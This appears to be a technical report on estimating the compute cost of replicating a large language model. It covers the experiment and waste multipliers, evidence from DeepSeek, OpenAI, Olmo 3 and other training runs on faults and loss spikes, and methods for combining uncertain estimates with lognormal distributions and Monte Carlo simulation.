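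DeepSeek says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", which is a large omission. V3 took two of its main design features from the earlier DeepSeek-V2. One of them, a form of attention that needs less memory, took several months to develop, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The 5,000 hours of post-training also leave out the compute for the R1 reasoning models, which DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason.

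The figure became controversial in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and some people took $6 million to be the price of matching the American labs. The investor Gavin Baker called that price wildly misleading and pointed to the exclusion in DeepSeek's report, according to Fortune (2025). Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's hardware spending over the company's history at well over $500 million.

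In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the comparison set the cost of training one model against entire company budgets. V3 was still several times cheaper to train, but Amodei thought that normal progress over the months between the two models explained the gap.

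We can't calculate K from DeepSeek's total hardware either. Amodei and Patel et al. both estimate that it has about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Running constantly for a year, those chips would supply 438 million GPU-hours, or 157 times what V3's official training took. But DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that finances it, and the two companies used them for trading, serving users and research.

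In a September 2026 advisory on how Chinese developers use American models, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) raise a different objection to the $5.6 million figure, calling it misleading because it omits the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and quotes an analyst who credits Chinese labs' progress to more efficient attention methods. Most of the American models that the agencies list came out after December 2024, so DeepSeek can't have used those for the run that the $5.6 million describes, but it could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list.

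The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what the final run would cost a team that rents GPUs at $2 per hour each. If K was between 2 and 5, the range Cottier used for GPT-3, computing for the whole project would have cost $11–28 million at the same rate.

### Research budgets at three companies

Another way to estimate K is to divide a company's total research budget by what it spent on final runs. Denain and Wu (2026) did this for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese companies had disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of each company's published models.

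A company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that started one quarter later. The last row of the table is 1 divided by the share that went to final runs:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | January–December 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
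| Release dates of the models | April 2024–March 2025 | January–December 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied K | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

These values of K are rough, and the $5 billion for OpenAI is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research for 2024. If the full research cost for 2024 was only $1 billion, K falls to about 8. The reports also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

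The cost of OpenAI's final runs is even less certain. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it, and Epoch AI estimated that this run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every input were at its high end. Both extremes are unlikely, but K could easily be half or twice the central value.

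MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million (90% interval $5–51 million) and that all of the company's final runs together cost about $32 million. Varying only the cost of Hailuo 02 across that interval moves K from about 7 to about 2. Without the Hailuo models, final runs made up 12.2% of research computing (90% interval 6.4–23.5%), so K is 8 (4–16). This is somewhat too high because the budget still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

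MiniMax's budget is also uncertain. Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, but Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for just the last three. Either the two figures cover different things or one is wrong. If MiniMax spent another $30 million in the missing quarter, its K would be 5.4 instead of 4.4. Comparing the same two sources suggests that 85% of Z.ai's spending for the year came in the second half. When spending grows that fast, matching it with models released two quarters later instead of one could change K considerably.

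Even with perfect data, these ratios would overstate K for a single replication. A company's research budget also pays for basic research, abandoned products, models it never releases, and experiments for next year's models, which are usually larger. A team replicating one existing model needs only the experiments relevant to that model. If those accounted for half of what each company spent outside its final runs, K would be 5.7 for OpenAI, 2.7 for MiniMax and 4.6 for Z.ai. The one-half share is arbitrary, but it shows how much K depends on what the estimator counts as part of the project.

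Other errors make the figures too low. Z.ai's budget covers only computing bought from other companies, so it excludes any research on its own servers. All three companies could also draw on research from earlier years, as DeepSeek did with V2, whereas a new team has to do that work itself or learn it from someone else.

### Evidence from single projects

Studies of single projects avoid most of the problem of unrelated research. The most detailed, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026), measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. Experiments, ablations and failed runs took 82.2% of all compute, so K was about 5.6.

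Morrison describes this as an increase of roughly 65% over the 50% in earlier work, which seems to understate the change. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which covers earlier models from the same institute, reports that development had about 50% of the environmental impact of the final training runs. Development was therefore a third of the total, and K was about 1.5. If this is the work Morrison means, K almost quadrupled between the two projects. Much of the increase may come from post-training, which now has several stages that each need their own experiments.

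Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is closer to the older pattern. Ablations and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the company's playbook. Cottier and colleagues collected similar evidence on GPT-3, BLOOM, OPT-175B and Meta's overall computing, and settled on a median K of 2.2.

| Project | Evidence | K |
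|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Training compute of the smaller published versions | At least 1.14 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Hours of computing before and during the final run | 1.5 |
| Allen Institute's earlier models | Environmental impact of development and training | About 1.5 |
| SmolLM3 | GPU-hours for ablations and debugging | Over 1.5 |
| Meta's AI work as a whole | One unit of experiments for every two of training, which includes some tuning and retraining | At least 1.5 |
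| OPT-175B | The developers' rough estimate of the total | About 2 |
| BLOOM | Smaller models took 63% of compute | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Development took 82.2% of compute | 5.6 |

Cottier also relied on a researcher at an industry lab for his 2022 estimate that K is between 2 and 5. The researcher thought preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much compute as the final run, which makes K at least 2. The researcher wouldn't have been shocked if a team learning to develop such a model from scratch needed ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run, which would make K 11.

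GPT-NeoX-20B fell below that supposed minimum. Stella Biderman, one of its lead contributors, put this down to earlier experience and some luck, but also told Cottier that the team had too little compute to test as much as it should have. So a low K can result from too little compute as well as from skill. A team that skips tests to save money takes a bigger risk that the final run will fail, and an estimator who uses K = 1.5 should allow for that risk elsewhere.

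K also changes with the size of the final run. If SmolLM3's experiments had come before a run ten times as large, K would have been about 1.05. A larger model does need larger experiments, but they don't have to grow in proportion. An estimator who reduces Q to allow for better training methods but keeps the same K is assuming that the experiments have become cheaper too, which may not be true. When Q changes by more than a factor of two or three, it is safer to estimate the cost of experiments in dollars and add it to the cost of the final run.

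### How much a follower can skip

Denain and Wu argue that if most of a leader's spending is on exploration, a competitor who already knows what the leader learned could in theory replicate the result for a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's figures suggest that a follower that needed no experiments would have a K of 1 instead of 10.

Published methods are the most obvious source of savings. DeepSeek's report describes V3's design in detail, so other teams can use its form of attention without spending months inventing it. They still have to make it work with their own data, chips and software. Meta's team kept most of GPT-3's published settings and still had a K of about 2 for OPT-175B. Some know-how also spreads informally. Biderman said the GPT-NeoX team spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

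Just knowing that an approach works can also save money, because the follower can stop testing alternatives. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, with comparable results, four months later. Amodei thought R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small amounts of spending still brought large gains. He expected this opportunity to disappear as companies scaled up the technique. Patel and colleagues agreed that early gains came cheaply, but thought R1 had needed considerable compute, especially to generate training data. Because the paper that introduced R1 gave no figure for compute, the case is only weak evidence of how much a follower spends, though it is good evidence that one can catch up quickly.

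Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which saves them some of the work of making their own training examples. NSA, CISA and FBI say this shortens development and lowers its cost, but they don't say by how much. Training on these outputs could lower K, because the team needs fewer experiments on data. It could also lower Q if better examples let the model learn from fewer tokens. Any access fees belong under data costs, outside the compute equation.

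If followers need fewer experiments, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, with 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu conclude that three cases with such wide error bars aren't enough to settle the question. MiniMax is also weak evidence, because without its video models its share is almost the same as Z.ai's.

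Training on the outputs of other companies' models doesn't explain the difference between MiniMax and Z.ai either. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would help to explain MiniMax's higher share, but the American agencies accuse Z.ai of this too. The specific campaigns the agencies describe also took place mostly or entirely after the spending that Denain and Wu analysed, in late 2025 for MiniMax and by mid-2026 for Z.ai.

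The share may be the wrong thing to measure. If a follower saves money on one set of experiments and spends it on another, for example to try to overtake the leader, its K stays the same. In dollars, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing outside its final runs, compared with $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai. Both followers produced competitive models with a small fraction of OpenAI's spending on exploration, but they didn't replicate OpenAI's models, so these figures don't show the saving on any particular one. The ideal evidence would be K for both an original model and its replication. GPT-3 and OPT-175B come closest, but direct evidence supports only the lower limit of 1.14 for GPT-3.

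Until better evidence appears, the following ranges seem reasonable for replicating one model in 2026. They are judgements from the cases above, and they include failed attempts before the final run:

| Actor | Range for K |
|---|---|
| Experienced team with a detailed published recipe | 1.5–3 |
| Experienced team whose target has a secret recipe | 2.5–6 |
| New team with a detailed published recipe | 3–6 |
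| New team whose target has a secret recipe | 4–10 |

### When copying outputs stops being replication

A team that starts from random parameters and trains a model to learn from its own larger model is replicating, as long as the estimate includes the compute for the larger model. Downloading another developer's parameters and training them further doesn't count, however well the result performs, because the team hasn't paid for most of the training.

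A harder case is a model that starts from random parameters but learns largely from the outputs of the model it is meant to match. Its developer paid for a full training run, but the project was possible only because the target model already existed and the developer could get its outputs. If the team could not have reached the same performance at about the same cost without those outputs, the figure is the cost of copying and doesn't apply to an actor without access to the target. That access may also become harder to get, since the agencies advise American developers to detect and disrupt large-scale copying.

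Small amounts of copied output don't matter much for this test and are hard to avoid. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. Any team that trains on recent web pages gets some of this text for free, so the estimate needs no adjustment for it.

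## Restarts, instability and failed runs

Even a team with a finished recipe rarely gets through the final run without losing some compute. The waste factor W covers compute lost to hardware faults, sudden jumps in the model's error, and runs that the team abandons or finds too weak to use.

### Hardware faults and checkpoints

The chips in a training run usually work in lockstep, so a fault in one stops them all. To limit how much work is lost, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else needed to continue. After a fault, the team replaces the broken machine, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

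Suppose a run has r faults per hour of useful training and saves a checkpoint every c hours. Each save pauses training for s hours, and each restart takes d hours. A fault comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so:

> W ≈ 1 + s ÷ c + r × (c ÷ 2 + d)

*MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pre-training takes, uses similar quantities. For example, with a fault every four hours, ten-minute restarts and one-minute saves, W depends on the checkpoint interval like this:

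| Time between checkpoints | W |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.30 |
| 1 hour | 1.18 |
| 22 minutes | 1.13 |
| 5 minutes | 1.25 |

The best interval between saves is √(2s ÷ r), which is 22 minutes here. Longer intervals mean fewer pauses but more repeated work after each fault.

Better engineering can nearly remove this trade-off. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. In the example, that would reduce W to 1.05, with nearly all of the remaining overhead coming from the restarts themselves.

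Larger clusters also lose more compute to faults. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of the run and leaves the total number of faults about the same, but each fault idles twice as many chips. With hourly checkpoints, W in the example rises from 1.18 to 1.35. An actor that trains for longer on a smaller cluster therefore saves some compute as well as capital.

At the largest scale, restarting after faults can take up most of a run's time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a 100,000-GPU cluster has a fault every 18 minutes. If each restart takes 10 minutes, only 8 of the 18 are useful and W is 2.25, even before counting repeated work. They divide the GPUs into groups so that only the group with the fault restarts while the others continue. This cuts the pause to 3 minutes and W to 1.25.

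### How much time real runs lose to faults

Salpekar and colleagues also report that a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for Llama 3.1 405B, though more than 90% of the time was still useful. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training Reflection's Beam took 21.9 days, 77% of which went into steps that the team kept. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days, and excluding that time raises the useful share to about 83%.

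| Run | Chips | Faults per 1,000 chips per day | W from lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 1,024 | At least 0.5 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.47 | Below 1.11 |
| Meta's later run | About 32,000 | 0.29, assuming eight GPUs per server | 1.03–1.05 |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | – | 1.03 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 0.83 | 1.20 |

OPT-175B's training run was very slow to recover from faults, though the faults don't seem to have been unusually frequent. If the 35 manual restarts by Meta's engineers account for all the lost time, the run lost 16–21 hours per restart. That estimate is too high if other interruptions also contributed, but Beam lost only about 47 minutes in each of its 103 recoveries.

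Beam's W of 1.20 leaves out the slow period after each restart. Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes, but it took 50 minutes to get back to 95% of normal speed. This lowered average utilization from 21% to 18%, so an estimator who uses 21% for U should multiply W by 21 ÷ 18, which brings it to 1.4. The operation count gives a slightly higher W of 1.5, because Beam's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take just under 2 million GPU-hours at 21% utilization, but the run used about 3 million. The remaining gap may come from the early part of the run, before the team had raised utilization to 21%.

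Spare chips also cost money. Reflection trained on 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, running less urgent work on them until they were needed. A team with no other work for its spares would pay 12.5% more per useful GPU-hour.

A restart can also harm the model without anyone noticing. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of errors in training software, describes a case where the software failed to restore one counter from the checkpoint. Training continued without an error message, but the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. The wasted compute doesn't show up in W until someone finds the error and repeats the work.

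### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error during training. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but others last long enough that the team has to return to a checkpoint from before the spike. Google's PaLM had about 20 spikes, and each time its team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike, according to *COPUS* (2026). Meta's engineers lowered OPT-175B's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, before restarting.

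These spikes seem to occur only with a particular combination of data and model state. Bad data alone can't explain them. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that when Google's team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, the spikes didn't recur.

The most detailed public record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and the team pre-trained it in two phases. They counted a spike episode whenever the loss rose more than five times its usual fluctuation above its recent median, including episodes on branches of the run that they later discarded:

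| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the finished run | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Spike episodes on the accepted path | 83 | 71 |
| Spike episodes on discarded branches | 184 | 38 |
| Share of episodes on discarded branches | 69% | 35% |
| Rollbacks of more than 250 steps | 29 | 11 |
| Deepest rollback | 4,217 steps | 3,761 steps |

The 69% is a share of spike episodes. The share of compute discarded is much smaller, and the rollback figures put limits on it. In phase 1, the team discarded about 11,000 steps if every rollback except the deepest was only just over 250 steps, and 122,000 if all 29 were as deep as the deepest. For phase 2, the limits are 6,000 and 41,000. Across both phases, rollbacks discarded between 4% and 27% of all pre-training compute. If the average rollback was a third as deep as the deepest in its phase, the share was 11%, which makes W about 1.12. The team's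 published training logs would allow an exact calculation. Each restart from the latest checkpoint adds at most about 250 discarded steps.

The share of episodes is so much higher partly because a spike counts again each time the team replays the same steps. Of the six attempts from one checkpoint that got as far as about step 199,540, five spiked near that step. A rollback of more than 3,000 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared further on. The run then resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a deeper rollback solved the problem. Each attempt may have repeated only a few steps, but if each restart took an hour, as at Reflection, forty restarts would have occupied the cluster for more than a day and a half.

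*DeepSeek-V4* also describes notable instability, with loss spikes that kept returning after rollbacks. The team linked them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two fixes. One limits how large certain values inside the model can get. The other chooses experts using a slightly older version of the parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, then later turns it off. DeepSeek says the total overhead was negligible but doesn't say how many spikes there were. The team can't fully explain why the fixes work, but other teams can still copy them, which should lower W for later replications.

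At the other extreme, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated loss spike in the entire pre-training run of a model with 11 billion active parameters. The developers credit close monitoring and the fixes it led to. But a smooth loss curve doesn't show whether there were hardware faults, so W for that run could still have been well above 1.

Spikes may also come late. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model from the same university, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. For K2-Horizon's largest model, only about half of the phase 1 episodes occurred that early. The team suspects this is because it kept the learning rate at its peak instead of gradually lowering it. A team that does the same can't assume the run is safe after the early stages.

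### When a whole attempt fails

Rollbacks preserve most of a run, but some attempts produce nothing usable. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and failed attempts stop after a fraction f of the full run. On average there are (1 − p) ÷ p failures before the first success, each costing f times as much as a full run. The expected cost of getting a working model is therefore the cost of a successful run multiplied by:

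> 1 + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.5, this is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. Other values give:

| Probability of success (p) | Failures stop at 10% of the run | At 50% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 2.17 | 3.33 |

Catching failures early saves a lot of money. A team with a 30% chance of success per run that stops bad runs at 10% pays less on average for a successful run than a team with a 60% chance that stops them halfway. But some problems can't be caught early. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes slow "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after long training, and a team may not discover that a model is too weak until after post-training.

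The 1.33 is an average, and no actor pays that amount. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.5, 60% of actors pay the cost of one run, 24% pay 1.5 times that and the rest pay at least double. An actor that budgets 1.33 times the cost of a run has 0.83 times that cost left after one failure, which isn't enough for another full run.

If every actor gives up after one failure, they spend an average of 0.8 of the cost of a run each, and 40% of them have no working model. The cost per working model across the group is still 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33 runs, so a funder who pays for all the attempts can use the formula.

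The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Teams usually learn from failure, which makes retrying cheaper. If the chance rises from 60% to 80% after the first failure, the multiplier falls from 1.33 to 1.25.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes a newly formed team that learned a lot from two pilot runs, which it stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens before training its 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion. After the first trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Together, the pilots used about a third as many tokens as the main run. An estimator can count them in K as experiments or in W as abandoned attempts, but not in both.

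But repeated failures can also have a common cause, such as an undetected flaw in the team's data, and retrying then helps less than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all actors have a 90% chance of success per attempt and the other half have 30%. The average chance is 60%, but if everyone keeps trying until they succeed, the average multiplier is 1.61 instead of 1.33, because the weaker actors need many more attempts. An actor that has already failed twice is probably one of the weaker ones, so its next attempt has a less than 60% chance of success.

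### Telling luck from skill

Even the people running a cluster often can't tell whether bad luck or a mistake caused a failure. Wan and colleagues examined 62 cases in which large training jobs crashed from an illegal memory access. Infrastructure, including broken hardware, caused 21, and users' code caused 41. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with chips that produced wrong numbers without reporting a fault, and some of the investigations took days.

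Instability that looks like bad luck may also come from a mistake in the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to texts with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. A team with stricter data cleaning would have avoided them.

In K2-Horizon, one team trained several models in much the same way. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models saw the same data in the same order, with settings adjusted for size, but the smaller one needed 43 rollbacks and the larger one 13. The 3.7-billion-parameter model needed only one. Differences in team skill can't explain these gaps. DeepSeek similarly had no rollbacks with V3 but serious instability with V4. One smooth run is therefore weak evidence that the same team's next run will be smooth.

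A long run has so many ordinary hardware faults that luck has little effect on their total. If Beam's 103 recoveries came from independent random faults, a repeat of the run would typically have between 93 and 113, and W would be between about 1.18 and 1.22. Skill can have a larger effect. After Reflection improved its fault detection and checkpointing, the useful share of time was 92% in the last 3.4 days of pre-training, up from 73%. Part of the earlier shortfall was time the cluster spent on other work, and 3.4 days is a short test, but the change is bigger than luck with ordinary faults would normally produce.

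Luck therefore affects W mainly through rare, expensive events, such as a recurring loss spike or a run the team has to abandon. A handful of published runs is too few to estimate how often these happen.

### Failures that nobody reports

Published evidence probably makes W look too low and p too high. Developers write reports about models they release, so most failed runs go unreported. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Verma's experience is with small post-training runs, but the incentive to leave out failures is at least as strong for expensive ones. If the true multiplier is 1.33 and the record includes only successful attempts, an estimate based on it is 25% too low.

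Even among successful runs, the published figures for lost time come disproportionately from good operators. Meta and ByteDance published theirs in papers presenting their fault-tolerance systems, and a company with a W of 2 has little reason to publish it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, also notes that little operational evidence is public. It describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. A team without access to other operators' records may therefore discover such problems only when it is already paying for the full cluster.

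Records from cluster operators are less selective than reports on finished models, because they include jobs that failed. ByteDance's records cover 778,135 training jobs and about 55,000 incidents over three months. In 17% of those incidents, engineers deliberately restarted a job to change its code or data. Some of these restarts save more time than they take by making the rest of the run faster, so not every interruption is a failure. The records don't show how many jobs produced a usable model, so they can't be used to calculate p.

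Given these gaps, W should have a wide range with more room above the published values than below them. The following ranges are judgements based on the cases above. They cover faults and rollbacks within a run that eventually succeeds, and assume that U is the utilization reached when training is running normally:

| Actor | Range for W |
|---|---|
| Experienced team on a cluster it has used before | 1.05–1.3 |
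| Experienced team with new hardware or an unfamiliar model design | 1.2–1.6 |
| New team | 1.3–2.5 |

The risk that a whole attempt fails needs a separate estimate of p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and f, the cost of a failed attempt as a fraction of the cost of a successful one. For a new team making its first large run, p = 0.6 is only a guess, and values from 0.4 to 0.9 are reasonable to try. With f = 0.5, the expected cost per working model ranges from 1.06 times the cost of a successful run at p = 0.9 to 1.75 times at p = 0.4.

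## Computing the average and its uncertainty

Each term of the cost equation now has a range, and the estimator must turn those ranges into an average cost across actors. Multiplying the average of each input doesn't generally give the average cost. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the resulting cost, and repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest cases, the average can be calculated by hand with a few formulas, which are also useful for checking a simulation.

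### Turning a range into a distribution

The cost equation only multiplies and divides, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

> ln(cost) = ln K + ln W + ln Q + ln P − ln F − ln U

A sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. If the logarithm of the cost is roughly normal, the cost is roughly lognormal, so it can't fall below zero and has a long tail of high values. The approximation is rough because the logarithm is a sum of only six terms, and it is worse if one term varies far more than the others. If every input is lognormal and independent, though, the cost is exactly lognormal.

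Two numbers define a lognormal distribution: the median, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Both follow from a 90% interval:

> median = √(low × high)
>
> σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29
>
> mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

The divisor is 3.29 because the middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of its centre. For Cottier's wider GPT-3 input of $0.5–8.1 million, the median is √(0.5 × 8.1), or $2.0 million. σ is ln(8.1 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 3.29, or 0.85, and the mean is 2.0 × exp(0.85² ÷ 2), or $2.9 million.

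The divisor is 2.56 for an 80% interval and 2.07 for a 70% interval, and it is easy to use the wrong one. *Numerical Methods for Combining Considerations*, a set of notes from a forecasting course, uses the simulation language Squiggle, which treats any range as a 90% interval. The course's ranges were 70% intervals, so the notes have to convert them first. Without the conversion, σ would be 37% too small.

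When independent lognormal factors multiply, the squares of their σ values add, so the combined range is narrower than the product of the separate ranges. Cottier and colleagues estimate the price of a GPU to within a factor of two and a run's chip-hours to within a factor of three. Adding the squares gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of 3.7, rather than the factor of six from multiplying the two. Their full simulation gave a similar range, 0.3 to 4 times the central figure.

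The lognormal doesn't suit every input. Cottier and colleagues use one for the experiment multiplier K, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. That puts 1.6% of the draws below 1, but K can't be less than 1 because a project's compute includes its final run. Applying the lognormal to K − 1 instead, with an interval of 0.2 to 3, rules out those values and keeps the same interval for K. However, the change in the distribution's shape lowers the median of K by about a fifth, from 2.2 to 1.8.

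### Simulating a population of actors

To get an average over actors, the simulation needs two levels, one for what all actors have in common and one for what differs between them:

1. List the types of actor and weight each by its share of the attempts.
2. For each type, set distributions for the inputs that differ between actors, such as U, K, W and the price an actor can negotiate.
3. Draw one value for each input that all actors share, such as the compute the model needs and the general level of chip prices.
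4. Keeping those values fixed, draw many actors. For each, pick a type at random according to the weights, draw its inputs and calculate its cost. Then average the costs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

Each pass through steps 3 and 4 gives one possible value of the average. The range of those values is the uncertainty about the average, while the range of costs within a single pass is the spread between actors.

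Cottier's three examples of teams that could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 can serve as a small population. His formula gives a total compute cost for the project of $0.98 million for the leading lab, $2.87 million for the startup and $8.61 million for the team of four. Suppose that labs make 40% of the attempts, startups 40% and small teams 20%. Suppose also that costs within each type are lognormal, with these figures as the averages and a 90% interval that spans a factor of four, and that the estimator knows the shared inputs to within a factor of 1.5 either way. The weights and both factors are invented for illustration.

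The average cost is then $3.3 million, and there are three different intervals to report:

| Quantity | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Spread of costs between actors | $0.6–10.5 million |
| Average cost over all actors | $2.2–4.9 million |
| Cost for one actor of unknown type | $0.5–11 million |

The $2.2–4.9 million interval is for the average cost across actors, and most of the labs and most of the small teams pay amounts outside it. Better information about the shared inputs would narrow this interval but would not change the spread of costs among them.

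More draws reduce only the noise of the simulation, not errors in the inputs. In this population, 50,000 simulated actors put the calculated average within about 1% of the exact value implied by the inputs. If only ten real actors attempt the replication, their actual average will typically differ from $3.3 million by about $1.1 million because of which ten they happen to be.

### Averaging two estimates or mixing two populations

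Cottier's average for GPT-3 combines two ranges, $1.5–2.3 million for OPT-175B and the wider $0.5–8.1 million. There are at least two ways to combine them, and each estimates a different quantity.

*Mixture distribution*, a page in the manual for the modelling program Analytica, explains the difference with a road on which 67% of vehicles are cars and 33% are trucks. The cars weigh 3,200 pounds on average, with a standard deviation of 300, and the trucks 12,000 pounds, with a standard deviation of 4,000. The weight of one vehicle picked at random follows a mixture of the two distributions, which has two peaks and a 90% interval of about 2,800 to 16,100 pounds. The total weight of 67 cars and 33 trucks has a distribution with only one peak. The average weight per vehicle, which is that total divided by 100, is 6,100 pounds, with a 90% interval of 5,700 to 6,500 pounds, a range that includes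 few of the individual vehicles.

In a simulation, mixing means choosing one of the two distributions at random for each draw and sampling only from that one. Averaging means sampling from both and taking the midpoint.

Treating each GPT-3 input as a lognormal gives a mean of $1.87 million for OPT-175B and $2.88 million for the wider range. With equal weights, the overall mean is $2.4 million by either method. The intervals differ:

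| Method | What it describes | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging as variables | The average bill for two projects, one from each input | $2.4 million | $1.2–5.0 million |
| Mixing as populations | The bill for one project, equally likely to come from either input | $2.4 million | $0.7–6.0 million |
| Cottier's published average | | $2.6 million | $1.4–5.3 million |

*Numerical Methods for Combining Considerations* gives a method for working out the mixture's interval by hand. Almost none of the OPT-175B distribution lies below $1 million or above $3 million, so both tails come from the wider input. Since that input has half the weight, the mixture's 5th and 95th percentiles are the wider input's 10th and 90th. The 10th percentile is 2.01 × exp(−1.28 × 0.85), or about $0.7 million, and the 90th is about $6.0 million.

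Cottier's published low end of $1.4 million is twice what an equal mixture of the two input distributions gives, so he can't have combined them that way. Averaging the inputs comes much closer but doesn't reproduce his interval either. Giving the wider input 55% of the weight in the average raises the high end to $5.3 million but lowers the low end to $1.1 million. If both inputs are lognormal, no choice of weights gives $1.4–5.3 million by either method. His appendix lists the inputs and the result but not the rule used to combine them, so anyone who reuses the interval should treat it as Cottier's judgement rather than the output of a known formula.

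Applying the lognormal formulas to the published interval would also be a mistake. They give a mean of $3.0 million, well above his $2.6 million.

More fundamentally, the two inputs measure different things. The OPT-175B interval reflects uncertainty about what one actor paid. The wider range mostly reflects variation between actors, since Cottier built it from a very efficient team and a very inefficient one. Averaging the two therefore gives neither the range that actors would pay nor a clean measure of uncertainty about the average cost.

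Even a mixture can mean two things. Analytica recommends it both for a population made up of several groups and for a forecaster unsure which of several situations applies, such as a stock trader waiting to hear whether regulators will approve a company's drug. For GPT-3, an equal mixture could mean that half of all actors resemble Meta, which makes the average cost $2.4 million. It could also mean a 50% chance that Meta is typical of everyone, in which case the average is either $1.9 million or $2.9 million. The simulation should draw the group separately for each actor in the first case, but only once per pass in the second.

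### Mean, median or geometric mean

"Average" can refer to the mean, the median or the geometric mean, which can differ widely in skewed distributions like these. In the example population, the mean is $3.3 million, the median is $2.0 million and the geometric mean is $2.1 million. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the costs and converting the result back into dollars. For an exact lognormal distribution, it equals the median.

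The mean is the only average that gives the total cost when multiplied by the number of actors. If 30 actors attempt the replication, they spend about $98 million together. Using the median would give $61 million, because the median doesn't reflect how expensive the small teams are. But about two thirds of the actors pay less than the mean, so the median better describes a typical project.

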